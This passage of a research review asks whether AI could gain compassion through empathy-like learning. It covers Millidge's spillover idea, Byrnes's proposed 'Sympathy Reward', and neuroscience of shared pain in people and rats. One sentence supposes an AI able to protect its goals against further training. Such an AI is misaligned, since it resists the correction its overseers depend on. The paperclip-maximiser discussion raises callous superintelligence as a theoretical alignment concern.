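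The simple learner ends up impartial. Going from comfort to pain lowers the predicted reward by 5 points whether it happens to the robot or to the cook, because the rule can't give more weight to one's pain than to the other's. The robot would damage its own gripper to save two cooks from burns. But it would do this because it can't represent the facts about its own reward, and its predictions are wrong by 2.5 points in all four situations. Any training that reduces those errors will push it towards the second rule.

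This suggests that more capable learners will have less spillover, other things being equal. A superintelligence would be extremely good at distinguishing similar situations with different consequences, and few distinctions are as easy to learn as the one between oneself and others. One commenter on Millidge's essay thought even fairly weak training would separate the two, since the difference is easy to detect and evidence of it is plentiful. Millidge agreed that strong training would probably eliminate the effect. He proposed it as a starting point that designers could strengthen with further training, not as a complete way to make AI safe.

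Spillover depends on how much correction the learner has had, as well as on its ability. Suppose the second learner has only ever experienced its own pain and comfort. "Pain" and "pain × self" then always have the same value, so it can't tell from experience which one predicts the reward. If it starts with every amount at zero and adjusts them gradually to reduce its errors, it will divide the −10 equally between the two. It then scores the cook's pain at −5, twice the spillover of the simple learner. A more capable learner can therefore have more spillover than a simple one until experience corrects it.

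That correction could be quick. If the remaining error shrinks by a tenth each time the robot sees the cook get burned, the score rises from −5 to about −0.5 after 22 burns. That could take a few months with a careless cook, but an AI in training might go through 22 examples in less than a second.

### What could preserve the spillover

The simplest way to preserve the spillover is to stop correcting it. Byrnes's argument assumes that learning never ends, as in a human brain, but engineers often train an AI and then freeze its parameters before releasing it. If they stopped training the robot while the cook's pain still had a score of −3, that score would remain. An AI that had become able to protect its goals might also preserve the spillover on its own, since it would already want the cook not to be in pain.

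However, engineers can't count on training to stop before it removes the spillover. Most of the tasks they want AIs to do centrally involve people, so training will often include situations in which someone else is pleased or hurt. Another commenter on Millidge's essay thought that a slight flinch at someone else's injury might survive because it would barely lower the AI's reward. But the spillover can help the cook only if it changes the AI's plans, which would lower the reward and make training much more likely to remove it.

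Prediction errors correct the spillover only if the reward doesn't depend on the prediction. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* describes a brain that produces the feelings it predicts for itself. A colleague who expects to feel bad when the cook is burned would therefore feel bad, and would never find her expectation mistaken. An AI's designers could build in a similar loop, but it could also sustain any other false expectation, such as a dread of harmless objects. A brain that worked this way would need some independent check on most of its predictions.

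Shared interests could also keep the score below zero. If the robot loses an average of 3 points whenever the cook is hurt, perhaps because he then drops pans on it, an accurate reward model will give his pain a score of −3. One participant in the discussion of *Against empathy-by-default* suggested that something like this happens to young social animals, whose welfare depends on that of the animals around them. They might learn that being nice benefits them, and since it nearly always does, they would have little reason to unlearn it.

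Byrnes answered that people readily abandon habits when their circumstances change. Driving was illegal and dangerous for him throughout his childhood, but he started without hesitation once he was old enough. Teenagers are also notorious for neglecting their parents' feelings while still depending on them. The participant replied that being nice, unlike not driving, remains useful in almost every setting. This may be true among people of roughly equal power, but it is a poor basis for trusting a superintelligence, which might eventually have nothing to gain from the cook. Accurate learning would then raise the score for his pain from −3 to 0. Even while the score was −3, the robot would be protecting itself from falling pans rather than acting for his sake.

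### A mechanism that generates the reward

Adults still care about others, so Byrnes needs to explain why learning doesn't remove their concern. He proposes that evolution gave humans a specific mechanism that makes another person's suffering unpleasant in its own right. In humans, a friend's pain is actually followed by a negative reward, so the reward model can learn that the pain is bad.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), he illustrates the difference with spiders. The genome can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that someone knows is behind the sofa. If only the sight of a spider produced a negative reward, people could close their eyes and feel better, and would soon learn not to fear hidden spiders. They need a system that generalises from seen spiders to hidden ones before the brain issues its reward, so that merely believing one is nearby produces a negative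 reward. Learning then preserves the fear, because the fear correctly predicts the reward. Millidge's spillover happens after the brain issues its reward, so learning can correct it.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes had described how the brain might do this for other people's feelings. He divides the brain into a learning system, mainly the cortex and a few neighbouring regions, and a steering system in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies innate reactions and rewards. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this division as a useful way to think about AI. The division makes compassion hard to explain, because the learning system builds its concepts from scratch and doesn't label them, so the steering system can't simply look up "the cook is in pain" among millions of learned patterns.

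His proposed solution uses the lasting overlap in meaning. Suppose the colleague hears the cook cry out:

1. Innate detectors for voices, faces and ways of moving turn on a signal in the steering system, which indicates that she is thinking about another person. Learning extends the signal to people she is only remembering or imagining.
2. For a fraction of a second, her brain pays less attention to her own body. Any concept of pain that is active at that moment is therefore probably about the cook.
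3. A predictor that learned from her own pain responds to the concept, because she uses much the same concept for his pain as for hers. Her brain has switched off learning in this predictor for the moment, so the absence of pain in her own hand doesn't correct it.
4. The steering system combines the predictor's output with the signal that she is thinking about someone else, and concludes that someone else seems to be suffering.
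5. If she regards the cook as a friend, the steering system issues a negative reward. If she regards him as an enemy, it issues a positive one. The reward is larger when the encounter seems important to her.

Byrnes says the brief simulation in the third step may be only a learned association between the cook and a concept of pain, so she need not take his perspective or feel his burn. The steering system can use this association to produce a reward even though it has no information about kitchens or hot pans. In *Reward Function Design*, he describes such drives as a crude form of interpretability, the practice of reading what a neural network represents from its internal activity. The reward depends on what she is thinking as well as what she does.

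Suppose the robot in the worked example has a similar mechanism, which issues a reward of −4 whenever the robot thinks of the cook in pain. The learner that can combine features will now score the cook's pain at −4, and further training will keep it there. Making the learner more capable no longer risks removing the robot's reaction to his pain. But if the robot comes to see him as an enemy, the mechanism will issue +4 instead, and the same learner will accurately learn to score his pain as good.

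Byrnes calls the friendly version "Sympathy Reward" and the reverse, for enemies, "Schadenfreude Reward". He argues that when the other person is thinking about us, the same circuit makes us want to win friends' approval or provoke enemies. People can avoid the unpleasantness of Sympathy Reward by looking away or by persuading themselves that the sufferer is fine, unimportant or not really a person. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone ever attends to a suffering friend. He suggests that people do so partly because they enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate, and partly because anxiety holds their attention.

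The circuit is a hypothesis. Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors that generalise from them, but he calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He hasn't located the signal for thinking about another person in the brain. His objection to spillover doesn't depend on this circuit, because if the circuit doesn't exist, something else must keep people's concern from disappearing, and an AI without that other mechanism would still lack the protection.

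Millidge's position is closer to Byrnes's than the titles of their essays suggest. In reply to Byrnes's chocolate example, Millidge proposed that the brain detects empathic reactions and passes them to another region, which rewards or punishes them depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. He thinks evolution built more complicated social emotions from spillover. Both therefore think that lasting human compassion depends on some further process, and they disagree mostly about how much spillover contributes without it.

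Byrnes was still working on how to build such a process into an AI in July 2026, when he published *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He imagines an AI that learns as the brain does, and assumes that it is callously indifferent to people until its programmers find a better reward function. They would give it versions of Sympathy Reward and the desire for approval, and leave out the drives directed at enemies.

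The AI would first need concepts of human emotions that the reward function could detect. It might get them by having such emotions itself. Byrnes leans towards an alternative in which the AI watches many videos of people and learns to predict them, and programmers find and label the emotion concepts it has formed. The programmers would then supply the motive by making the reward function respond when the AI used those concepts while attending to a person. If this worked, the AI would not need to feel the cook's pain, or any pain of its own, to want his pain to stop.

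The AI's designers would also have to decide whose feelings counted. In humans, the innate detectors respond reliably to family members and not to bacteria, but people disagree about flies. An AI whose detectors were too narrow might treat humans as most humans treat bacteria, while one whose detectors were too broad might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes's instinct is to tune the AI to people and let animals benefit from whatever concern people have for them. That care would be narrower than the concern for all sentient life that Sutskever hoped would emerge from a shared circuit.

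## What happens in a human brain that represents another's pain

Sutskever's suggestion and Millidge's spillover mechanism both start from the idea that people represent another's pain partly with the same brain processes they use for their own. Neuroscientists have tested this idea by scanning people's brains, by dulling people's pain, and by recording from single cells in rats.

### Shared regions and separate patterns

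*Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (Singer et al., 2004) studied couples. The woman in each couple lay in an fMRI scanner, which estimates brain activity from changes in blood flow. Sometimes she received a painful shock, and sometimes a signal indicated that her partner, who was in the same room, was receiving one. Both events activated the anterior insula, deep in the side of the brain, and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere. These responses were stronger in women with higher empathy scores. The areas that register where and how something touches the body responded only to the woman's own shocks.

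Singer and colleagues concluded that empathy involves the emotional side of pain but not the sensory side. In Grahek's terms, the woman in the scanner would share some of the unpleasantness of her partner's shock but not the sensation. This would support Sutskever's view, because the urge to make pain stop comes from its unpleasantness.

However, the insula and the cingulate cortex respond to many things besides pain. In a database of more than 3,500 brain-imaging studies, they are among the regions most often active, whatever the task. Learning that your partner is being hurt is upsetting and hard to ignore, so the overlap might reflect alarm or attention. A 2018 meta-analysis, *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?*, compared empathy for pain with empathy for other unpleasant states. Both activated parts of the left anterior insula and the cingulate cortex. Empathy for pain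 activated some areas more strongly, including other parts of those two regions, so the response may not be completely general.

Krishnan, Woo and colleagues made the most serious challenge to the idea of shared pain in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (2016). They applied painful heat to the forearms and feet of 28 participants. They also showed the participants pictures of injured hands and feet and asked them to imagine the injuries happening to their own bodies. The participants rated the intensity of the pain after each trial.

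Instead of asking which regions responded, the researchers looked for patterns of activity across the whole brain that rose and fell with these ratings. For felt pain, they used a pattern that earlier studies had established. For observed pain, they trained a new one and tested it on people whose data they had left out of the training. They then checked how often each pattern could tell strong pain from weak pain:

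| Pattern | Felt pain | Observed pain |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on felt pain | 100% | 32% |
| Trained on observed pain | 64% | 100% |

Neither 32% nor 64% differed significantly from the 50% expected from guessing. The patterns for felt and observed pain did not resemble each other, even within the insula and the cingulate cortex, where both kinds of pain produced activity. The pattern for observed pain relied more on regions that people use to think about others' thoughts and intentions. In a separate group of 15 people, the felt-pain pattern again responded more to shocks than to pictures of pain, and the observed-pain pattern responded more to the pictures.

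These results make it unlikely that someone looking at an injury has a fainter copy of the whole state of being in pain, but the two states could still share a smaller component. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the most sensitive way to find one would have been to train a single pattern on both kinds of pain, which they did not do. Heat on the skin also differs from a photograph in many ways besides who is in pain, and a photograph of a stranger's foot is less gripping than a shock to one's partner a few feet away.

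Researchers still disagree about what felt and observed pain share in the brain. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, a paper from January 2025, describes a former consensus that the two are closely connected, and two challenges to it. Some critics think the shared activity represents something more general, such as arousal or unpleasantness. Others deny that there are any shared representations of pain.

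### Dulling a person's own pain

Researchers can also test for a shared process by changing how much pain people feel and seeing whether their response to other people's pain changes too. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, tested 102 people this way, giving 49 of them an inactive treatment presented as a strong painkiller. They then delivered shocks to the participants and to another person in the scanner room.

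People given the placebo rated their own shocks as less painful than the control group did, by 0.79 standard deviations. They also thought the other person was in less pain, by 0.52 standard deviations, and found it less unpleasant to watch, by 0.44. Activity in the insula and the cingulate cortex was also lower for both their own shocks and the other person's. The researchers had told them that the other person's pain was unchanged.

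Placebo painkillers work partly by releasing the brain's own opioids. In a second experiment, Rütgen and colleagues gave 50 people the placebo and also gave half of them naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors. The people who took naltrexone reported more pain from their own shocks, attributed more pain to the other person, and found the other person's shocks more unpleasant to watch. Naltrexone apparently cancelled the placebo's effect on all three.

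This is better evidence of a shared process than overlapping activity in a scanner, but inference could also explain it. Someone who has just found the shocks mild may infer that they are mild for everyone. If the colleague touches the cook's pan and finds it only warm, she will worry less about his hand, whether or not she was sharing his pain before. Naltrexone wouldn't rule this out, because it makes a person's own shocks feel worse and so changes what they would infer about someone else's.

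Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, tried to reduce the influence of such beliefs. They tested 35 people twice, once with naltrexone and once with an inactive pill, and told them that both pills were meant to improve the brain scans. The researchers expected naltrexone to make people's own pain worse and to increase their empathy. Instead, people on naltrexone rated their own shocks as less painful and the other person's shocks as less unpleasant to watch, although their estimates of that person's pain did not fall significantly.

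The two changes went in the same direction, which is consistent with a shared process. But the effects were modest, the drug did the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, and it did not change how long people could keep a hand in cold water. A technical fault also left the team without usable brain scans from the task.

Braunstein and colleagues note that the placebo studies all come from their own laboratory in Vienna and that no other laboratory has replicated them, but they cite similar results with acetaminophen, a real painkiller. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports a related effect from hypnosis. For *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* (2020), Zhao, Liu and colleagues in Beijing selected people who responded well to placebos. They found that a placebo reduced activity in the posterior insula when these people looked at pictures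 of pain. This only partly supports the Vienna results, because Singer's team had found that the posterior insula responds only to a person's own pain.

The Vienna laboratory has also tested the limits of the effect. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) used a placebo to dull pain in one hand in 45 people. When participants looked at pictures of other people's hands in pain, the placebo had a general effect on their empathy, but it did not reduce empathy for pain in the matching hand any more than for pain in the other hand. If people do share others' pain, they don't seem to map each injury onto the same part of their own body. In *Beyond Sharing Unpleasant Affect*, Rütgen, Wirth and colleagues (2021) compared pain with unpleasant touch and concluded that the brain's opioids play a pain-specific role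 in empathy.

### Single cells that respond to both

Each point in an fMRI image combines the activity of thousands of cells or more, so a region could respond to both a person's own pain and another's even if no single cell did. Researchers first found mirror neurons in macaques, in an area that controls movement. Recordings from neurological patients later suggested that the human anterior cingulate cortex contains similar cells for pain, but the evidence was very limited. In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019) looked for these cells in rats.

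Researchers implanted electrodes in 17 rats and recorded from them in three situations. In the first, the rat watched another rat receive foot shocks. In the second, a laser painfully heated the rat's own paw or tail. In the third, the rat heard a tone it had learned to associate with shocks, which frightened it without hurting it.

The researchers could follow 84 individual cells through all three situations. Of these, 59 responded to the other rat's shocks, and 28 of the 59 also responded to the rat's own pain from the laser. Only 3 of those 28 also responded to the frightening tone, so most of the 28 weren't simply reacting to anything bad. Another 11 of the 59 responded to the tone but not to the laser.

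The team then trained a program to estimate from the cells' activity how strong a shock the other rat was getting. Without further training, the program could also estimate the strength of the laser aimed at the observer, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.66 with the true values. When the researchers trained it on the observer's own pain instead, it could not estimate the other rat's shocks unless it used only 11 cells that responded to both. Some of the cells that best register a rat's own pain therefore carry little information about another rat's pain.

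Finally, the researchers used a drug to silence the region in six other rats and injected eight more with salt water. The rats with the silenced region froze much less while watching another rat get shocked, but just as much when they heard the tone.

These experiments show that some cells in a mammal's brain respond both to its own pain and to another animal's. The cells' function is less clear. The drug silenced the whole region, not just the mirror neurons, so those cells may not have caused the freezing. Carrillo and colleagues also caution that they would have to test many other emotions before concluding that the cells respond specifically to pain.

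Simple association may also explain why these cells respond to another rat's pain. All the observers had received shocks a few weeks earlier, and rats without that experience show little distress when they watch another rat being shocked. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that a rat in pain hears its own squeaks, so its brain links the sound to the cells active at the time. Another rat's squeak can then activate the same cells. On this account, the observer doesn't need a model of the other rat's mind. An AI might never form such a link if its own version of pain never came with signals like those people give when hurt.

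Even if the cells make the observer feel something like pain, it may not understand that the pain belongs to the other rat. Carrillo and colleagues call this emotional contagion, and distinguish it from empathy, which includes knowing whose feeling it is. Contagion is more than copying behaviour. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents*, a 2023 review, notes that observers don't imitate the jumps of a shocked rat, and that two frightened rats don't freeze at exactly the same moments. But catching another's fear is useful even to an animal that cares only about itself, because whatever hurt its neighbour may hurt it next.

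### Rats that avoid hurting other rats

Freezing doesn't help the rat being shocked, so Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues gave rats a choice that affected a neighbour (*Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, 2020). Each rat could press either of two levers for the same amount of food. Once it preferred one, the researchers made that lever also shock a rat next door.

Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues report that, on average, the rats used their preferred lever less once it hurt the neighbour. Both males and females did this, and knowing the neighbour made no difference, though some rats changed their behaviour much more than others. When the team used a drug to silence the anterior cingulate cortex, the rats avoided harm less. They could still adapt their behaviour in other ways, so the drug hadn't just made them unable to change levers.

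This links a brain region involved in sharing distress to a choice that spares another animal. The rats would give up a lever they liked, but according to *Exploring rodent prosociality*, a 2025 review, they avoided harm less when the harmful lever gave three pellets and the harmless one gave only one. The review also describes a later version of the task by Hess and colleagues, in which one lever delivered food but also shocked the neighbour, and the other did neither. Females gave more shocks than males in that version.

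A limit doesn't prove that the rats' motive was selfish, since people who care about others also let other things outweigh their concern. The more serious problem is that changing levers also stops the squeaking next door, so if the noise is unpleasant, a rat has a reason to switch even if it doesn't care about its neighbour. *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, a 2018 study, found that much of what rats did around a distressed companion could be described as self-interested. Christian Keysers, one of the researchers behind the lever experiment, told Neuroscience News that he didn't know whether the rats' motivation was selfish or altruistic, and that the motives behind people's good deeds aren't always clear either.

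### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. If people always had to revive their own pain to understand or respond to someone else's, those born without it should be unable to do either.

Danziger and colleagues scanned people with this condition while they observed others in pain. *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, reports that the patients' anterior insula and part of their cingulate cortex became active, as in other people. Patients who scored higher on emotional empathy had stronger responses in parts of the prefrontal and cingulate cortex. *Pain suffering and the self* reports that such patients also feel distress when they look at images of injured bodies. People born without a limb also feel distress when they see that limb injured in someone else.

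These cases are evidence against interpreting activity in the insula and the cingulate cortex as a revived memory of pain, because these patients have no such memory. However, their brains may produce this activity in a different way from other people's. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* notes that the patients also used additional prefrontal regions, perhaps because they were working out what the other person felt. The paper adds that a lifetime without pain may have changed how their brains developed, so they may not be a good guide to how empathy works in everyone else.

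Patients who have never felt pain can recognise it in others and find it upsetting, although Pearce holds that they cannot adequately represent it. They have other unpleasant experiences, such as fear and grief, and may draw on those when they see someone hurt. An AI with no unpleasant experiences would have nothing comparable to draw on.

### People who feel the touch they see

Mirror-touch synaesthetes feel a touch on their own face when they see someone else touched on the cheek. Pearce likens them to a full-spectrum superintelligence. In a passage that Qualia Computing's *Empathetic Super-Intelligence* (2016) quotes, he says that it is "not possible" for a mirror-touch synaesthete to act in a hostile way towards another sentient being.

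Researchers usually begin by asking people whether they have such experiences, and then show them videos. In *Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy*, Baron-Cohen, Robson and colleagues (2016) showed viewers 32 short clips of someone touching a person or an object, such as a fan or a lamp, and asked what they felt and where. They also describe a 2007 test by Michael Banissy and Jamie Ward that depends less on self-report. Banissy and Ward asked ten synaesthetes to say where they had been touched. They answered faster when the physical touch matched the one they felt from watching, and did worse when the two conflicted.

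The usual estimate is that 1.6% of people have mirror-touch synaesthesia, based on a sample of students. Feeling pain at the sight of another's pain seems much more common, and *Why vicarious experience is not an instance of synesthesia* cites an estimate of about 30%. Some of these reports may depend on how readily people produce experiences in response to suggestion. In *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, a 2020 study, people who were easier to hypnotise reported more pain when they watched others being hurt. This explained only about 7 or 8% of the variation among 404 people, so hypnotisability can't account for everything they reported.

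It is also unclear whether synaesthetes understand other people's minds better. *Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch*, a 2024 review, describes two explanations of their synaesthesia that could both be true. One is that the brain areas that register touch are overactive, and the other is that synaesthetes have trouble distinguishing their own bodies from other people's. Pearce regards the sense of being a separate centre of the world as an illusion, so he might welcome the second explanation. But a person who feels someone else's touch as a touch on her own cheek is mistaken about where it happened. Some of the synaesthetes in Baron-Cohen's study also felt a touch when they saw someone touch an object, even though an object has no experience for them to share.

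Baron-Cohen and colleagues compared 46 mirror-touch synaesthetes with 46 people without synaesthesia. The synaesthetes who completed an empathy questionnaire averaged 43.3 out of 80, not significantly different from the others' 47.7. The synaesthetes were no better at recognising emotions from photographs, and scored lower on questions about social skills. Banissy and Ward's ten synaesthetes had scored higher than other people on questions about emotional reactions, but the larger study did not reproduce that result.

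In the wider group of 135 synaesthetes that Baron-Cohen's team recruited, 30% also reported an autism diagnosis. This figure probably can't be generalised to all synaesthetes, because the team recruited partly through the website of an autism research centre. The questionnaires are also a poor test of Pearce's claim, since people may not describe their own kindness accurately.

Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes*, tested whether people would give up money to reduce another person's pain. They compared 13 women who said they felt others' pain on their own bodies with 18 people who said they did not. Each participant watched a video, which they believed was live, of a woman receiving a painful shock or a slap on the hand. The participant then received six credits and could give up any number to make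 the next shock or slap weaker. At the end, the researchers paid participants ten cents for each credit they had kept.

The synaesthetes gave up an average of 3.32 credits per trial, and the others 1.94. The first shock or slap had an average intensity of about 4 on a scale where 1 meant a simple touch, and each credit lowered the intensity of the next one by one point. So the synaesthetes paid about enough to remove the pain, while the others paid enough to reduce its intensity by about half. The synaesthetes also increased their donations more steeply as the pain grew worse. Over all 60 trials, they gave up an average of about €8 more each than the others did.

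This is the best evidence that people who feel others' pain are kinder, but the study was small, and the researchers grouped people by asking them at the end of the experiment whether they feel other people's pain. A woman who had just given up money to spare a stranger pain may have been more willing to say yes. When the researchers grouped participants by a separate questionnaire instead, the difference was in the same direction, but the evidence for it was weak. In an earlier study, Ioumpa and colleagues found that mirror-sensory synaesthetes also gave more money to a stranger who was not in pain, so their generosity may not depend on feeling pain at that moment.

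The brain scans give some reason to doubt that felt and observed pain are completely separate. The pattern Krishnan's team had used for felt pain was more active when participants gave more, and so were the pattern for observed pain and a third associated with guilt. But people generally gave more when they saw more pain, so this correlation doesn't show that a shared feeling caused the donations. None of the three patterns distinguished the synaesthetes from the other participants.

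Even a large and reliable difference between the groups would not support Pearce's claim that hostility is impossible for a synaesthete. None of these experiments gave participants a strong reason to hurt someone or recorded whether they ever had done so. Pearce could reply that human synaesthetes share only touch or pain, while a full-spectrum superintelligence would share a person's whole point of view. If so, human synaesthetes provide little evidence about how such a mind would behave.

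The donations also don't show whether the synaesthetes were acting for the woman's sake. If they felt pain when they watched her, they had a reason to donate even if they didn't care about her. A participant who wanted the second video to be less painful to watch and one who wanted the woman to suffer less would both have given up credits. Ioumpa and colleagues propose that future experiments separate concern for the victim from a wish to end one's own distress.

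## People who understand suffering and are not moved by it

In the 2013 thread, the commenter shminux thought that some humans showed Pearce to be wrong. He said that psychopaths understand very well when other people are suffering but don't empathise with them. A psychopath may even read feelings better than most people do, and use that skill to lure a victim. Shminux said he had also dealt with narcissists who were excellent at manipulation and could imitate normal human reactions, but had almost no capacity for empathy. He saw no reason why a paperclip maximiser couldn't understand suffering as well as these people do and care as little about it.

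Psychopathy is a disorder whose features include callousness, shallow emotions, lack of guilt, impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour. *The anatomy of empathy*, a review of research on how people share one another's experiences, calls it "perhaps the archetypal empathy disorder". Researchers usually measure it in prisoners with a checklist that a trained assessor fills in from an interview and the prisoner's file. Scores go up to 40, and researchers often treat 30 or more as psychopathy.

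Pearce first answered that psychopaths have a profound cognitive deficit. Shminux replied that psychopaths might call it a cognitive advantage, and accused Pearce of redefining intelligence to exclude the counterexample. Pearce then conceded that a psychopath knows his victims suffer and can often predict other people's behaviour better than they can themselves. But he argued that a psychopath cannot represent another person's point of view "as though it were literally his own". If he could, Pearce said, he couldn't wantonly harm anyone, because "it would be like harming himself".

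Pearce thought psychopaths differ from other people only in degree, and he suspected that all humans are partly psychopathic by the standards of posthuman minds.

After this exchange, both men accepted that someone can predict suffering and know it is real without being moved by it. Pearce's remaining claim was that the psychopath's representation of his victim lacks something that would make him stop.

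### How well psychopaths read other people

Studies of psychopaths' skill at reading people have produced mixed results. *Reduced embodied simulation in psychopathy*, a brain-imaging study, compared 11 imprisoned psychopaths with 18 healthy people on tasks such as recognising emotions and working out what someone else was feeling. The psychopaths performed about as well overall, but a group of 11 is too small to rule out a moderate deficit. Their amygdala, a region that helps to register threats, was less active when they inferred other people's feelings. *Neural responses to morally laden interactions in female inmates with psychopathy* cites evidence that psychopathic people are less accurate at inferring emotions, and adds that findings about how they process emotions don't always hold for women. Prison studies may also miss the most skilful manipulators, who are presumably less likely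 to be imprisoned.

Shminux's argument works even if psychopaths aren't especially good at reading minds. A psychopath who sometimes mistakes fear for surprise in a photograph still knows that someone begging him to stop is terrified. Many kind people are also bad at reading faces, so a modest loss of accuracy can't explain why he doesn't stop.

Failing to take other people's perspectives may matter more than being unable to. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of psychopathy and moral decisions, cites a finding by Drayton and colleagues that psychopathic people can take someone else's perspective when they try, but don't do so automatically. When a cook burns his hand, most of his colleagues think about how it feels for him without trying, but a psychopathic colleague might have to decide to.

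### Empathy on request

Harma Meffert and colleagues reported similar evidence from brain scans in 2013. The Dutch authorities agreed to bring 18 offenders with psychopathy from secure institutions to a laboratory in Groningen. TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*, which reprints a press release about the study, describes the experiment's three parts. First, the researchers told the offenders and a control group to watch short clips as they would a favourite film. The clips showed one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. Then the researchers showed everyone the clips again and asked them to try to feel what one of the actors was feeling. Finally, the researchers touched the participants' own hands in similar ways to see which brain regions responded.

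During the first viewing, brain regions that respond to a person's own actions, sensations and emotions were less active in the offenders than in the control group. When the researchers asked everyone to empathise, the difference almost disappeared. In The Scientist's *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize*, Christian Keysers, the study's senior author, says that psychopaths "have a switch to turn it on and off", and that it seems to be off by default.

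If Keysers is right, the offenders' indifference may explain why they don't represent other people's pain, rather than the other way round. They could represent it with much the same brain regions as everyone else, but wouldn't do so without a reason. According to the press release, this combination might make psychopaths callous when they harm their victims and cunning when they try to seduce them, but nobody has established whether they turn their empathy on and off on their own to suit the situation.

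The experiment also doesn't show that the offenders felt anything for the actors or would have treated them better. The review *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the interpretation "somewhat speculative" because the evidence comes only from brain activity.

A larger study found that asking wasn't enough. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners in North America. Of these, 37 scored 30 or more on the psychopathy checklist and 40 scored 20 or less. The men looked at pictures of hands and feet, some in painful situations, such as a finger caught in a door. The researchers sometimes told them to imagine this happening to themselves, and sometimes to somebody else.

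The men with high scores responded more strongly than low scorers in parts of the insula and the cingulate cortex when they imagined themselves in pain, but less strongly in the insula when they imagined someone else in pain. All the groups showed a response in the right amygdala when they imagined their own pain, but the high scorers did not when they imagined another person's.

The instructions may explain why the two studies disagree. Meffert's team asked offenders to feel what an actor was feeling, and a man might do that by imagining himself in the actor's place. Decety's team treated imagining oneself as a separate task, and the high scorers responded strongly to it. The studies also used different images, and Meffert's sample was small.

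Both sets of results are compatible with psychopathic men representing pain vividly when they imagine it as their own. That gives Pearce's answer some support, since he thought a psychopath would stop hurting people if he represented their pain this way. Decety and colleagues suggest that therapists could use some psychopaths' reaction to imagining themselves in pain to attach emotion to the outcomes of their dealings with other people. Nobody knows whether this would change how they behave. *Rational, emotional, or both?* leaves open whether thinking deliberately about other people's emotions changes psychopathic people's moral decisions, and in which direction.

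### Psychopaths' own fear and pain

If psychopaths hardly felt fear or pain, Pearce could say that they had suffered too little to understand anyone else's suffering. There is some evidence that they feel little fear. In an experiment David Lykken published in 1957, people had to learn a long sequence of correct levers, and some of the wrong levers gave them an electric shock. Psychopathic offenders learned the sequence about as well as other people but were worse at avoiding the shocks.

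But the deficit may depend on attention. Decety and colleagues cite research suggesting that psychopathic people can react more strongly to a threat when it has their full attention. They think the same may be true of pain, which would explain why the high scorers responded so strongly when they imagined their own injuries. Such a man knows what pain is like but may not think about it while pursuing something else.

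This is a problem for Pearce's claim that harming another person would be like harming oneself. A man who keeps pressing a lever that shocks him knows exactly how the shock feels. If he treated a stranger's pain just as he treats his own, he would shock the stranger too. People without the disorder also hurt themselves to get something they want, as marathon runners do.

Pearce's word "wantonly" also matters here, because a psychopath who felt his victim's pain might lose any reason to hurt him for fun, but a paperclip maximiser would never have had that reason.

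### Unfair players, rival fans and needles

Ordinary people's reactions to pain also depend on whose pain it is. In *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others*, Singer, Seymour and colleagues (2006) had 16 men and 16 women play a money game with two strangers, who were really actors. A volunteer could send another player ten points, and that player then decided how many points to send back. The researchers tripled the points sent in each direction. One actor sent back large amounts and the other small ones. As the researchers expected, the volunteers liked the fair actor much better.

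Each volunteer then lay in a scanner with one actor on either side. Mirrors let the volunteer see all three people's hands, and a coloured arrow showed who was about to get a shock and whether it would hurt. The front part of the insula responded in both men and women when the fair player was in pain. When the unfair player was in pain, the response was only slightly smaller in women, while men showed no increase.

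Men also had more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, when the unfair player was in pain than when the fair one was. This difference was greatest in the men who expressed the strongest desire for revenge. Singer and colleagues caution that other experiments need to confirm the difference between the sexes, because the men may have reacted more strongly to physical punishment than they would to a financial penalty.

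The men knew as much about the unfair player's pain as about the fair player's, and only their opinion of the two players differed. They had felt the shocks themselves, and the arrow gave them the same information about both players.

Loyalty to a group can have a similar effect. *Neural Responses to Ingroup and Outgroup Members' Suffering Predict Individual Differences in Costly Helping* (Hein, Silani and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which football fans watched a supporter of their own team or of a rival team receive painful shocks. The fans could then reduce the other man's pain by taking some of it themselves. Activity in the anterior insula best predicted whether they would help a supporter of their own team. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and a low opinion of the rival best predicted refusing to help him. This is better evidence than Singer's experiment that sharing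 someone's pain can lead to a sacrifice for him, because Singer's participants had no chance to help.

Professional experience can weaken the response without any hostility. *Expertise Modulates the Perception of Pain in Others* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2007) compared how physicians who practised acupuncture and people with no such experience responded to images of needles going into mouths, hands and feet. The insula and the cingulate cortex responded in the untrained group. They showed no significant response in the physicians, who had more activity in regions that help to control emotions and to think about other minds. Some of this difference may come from knowing that acupuncture needles hurt less than they appear to. A doctor who doesn't wince at a needle can still want her patient to recover as much as anyone does, so a weak response in the insula is not a reliable sign of indifference.

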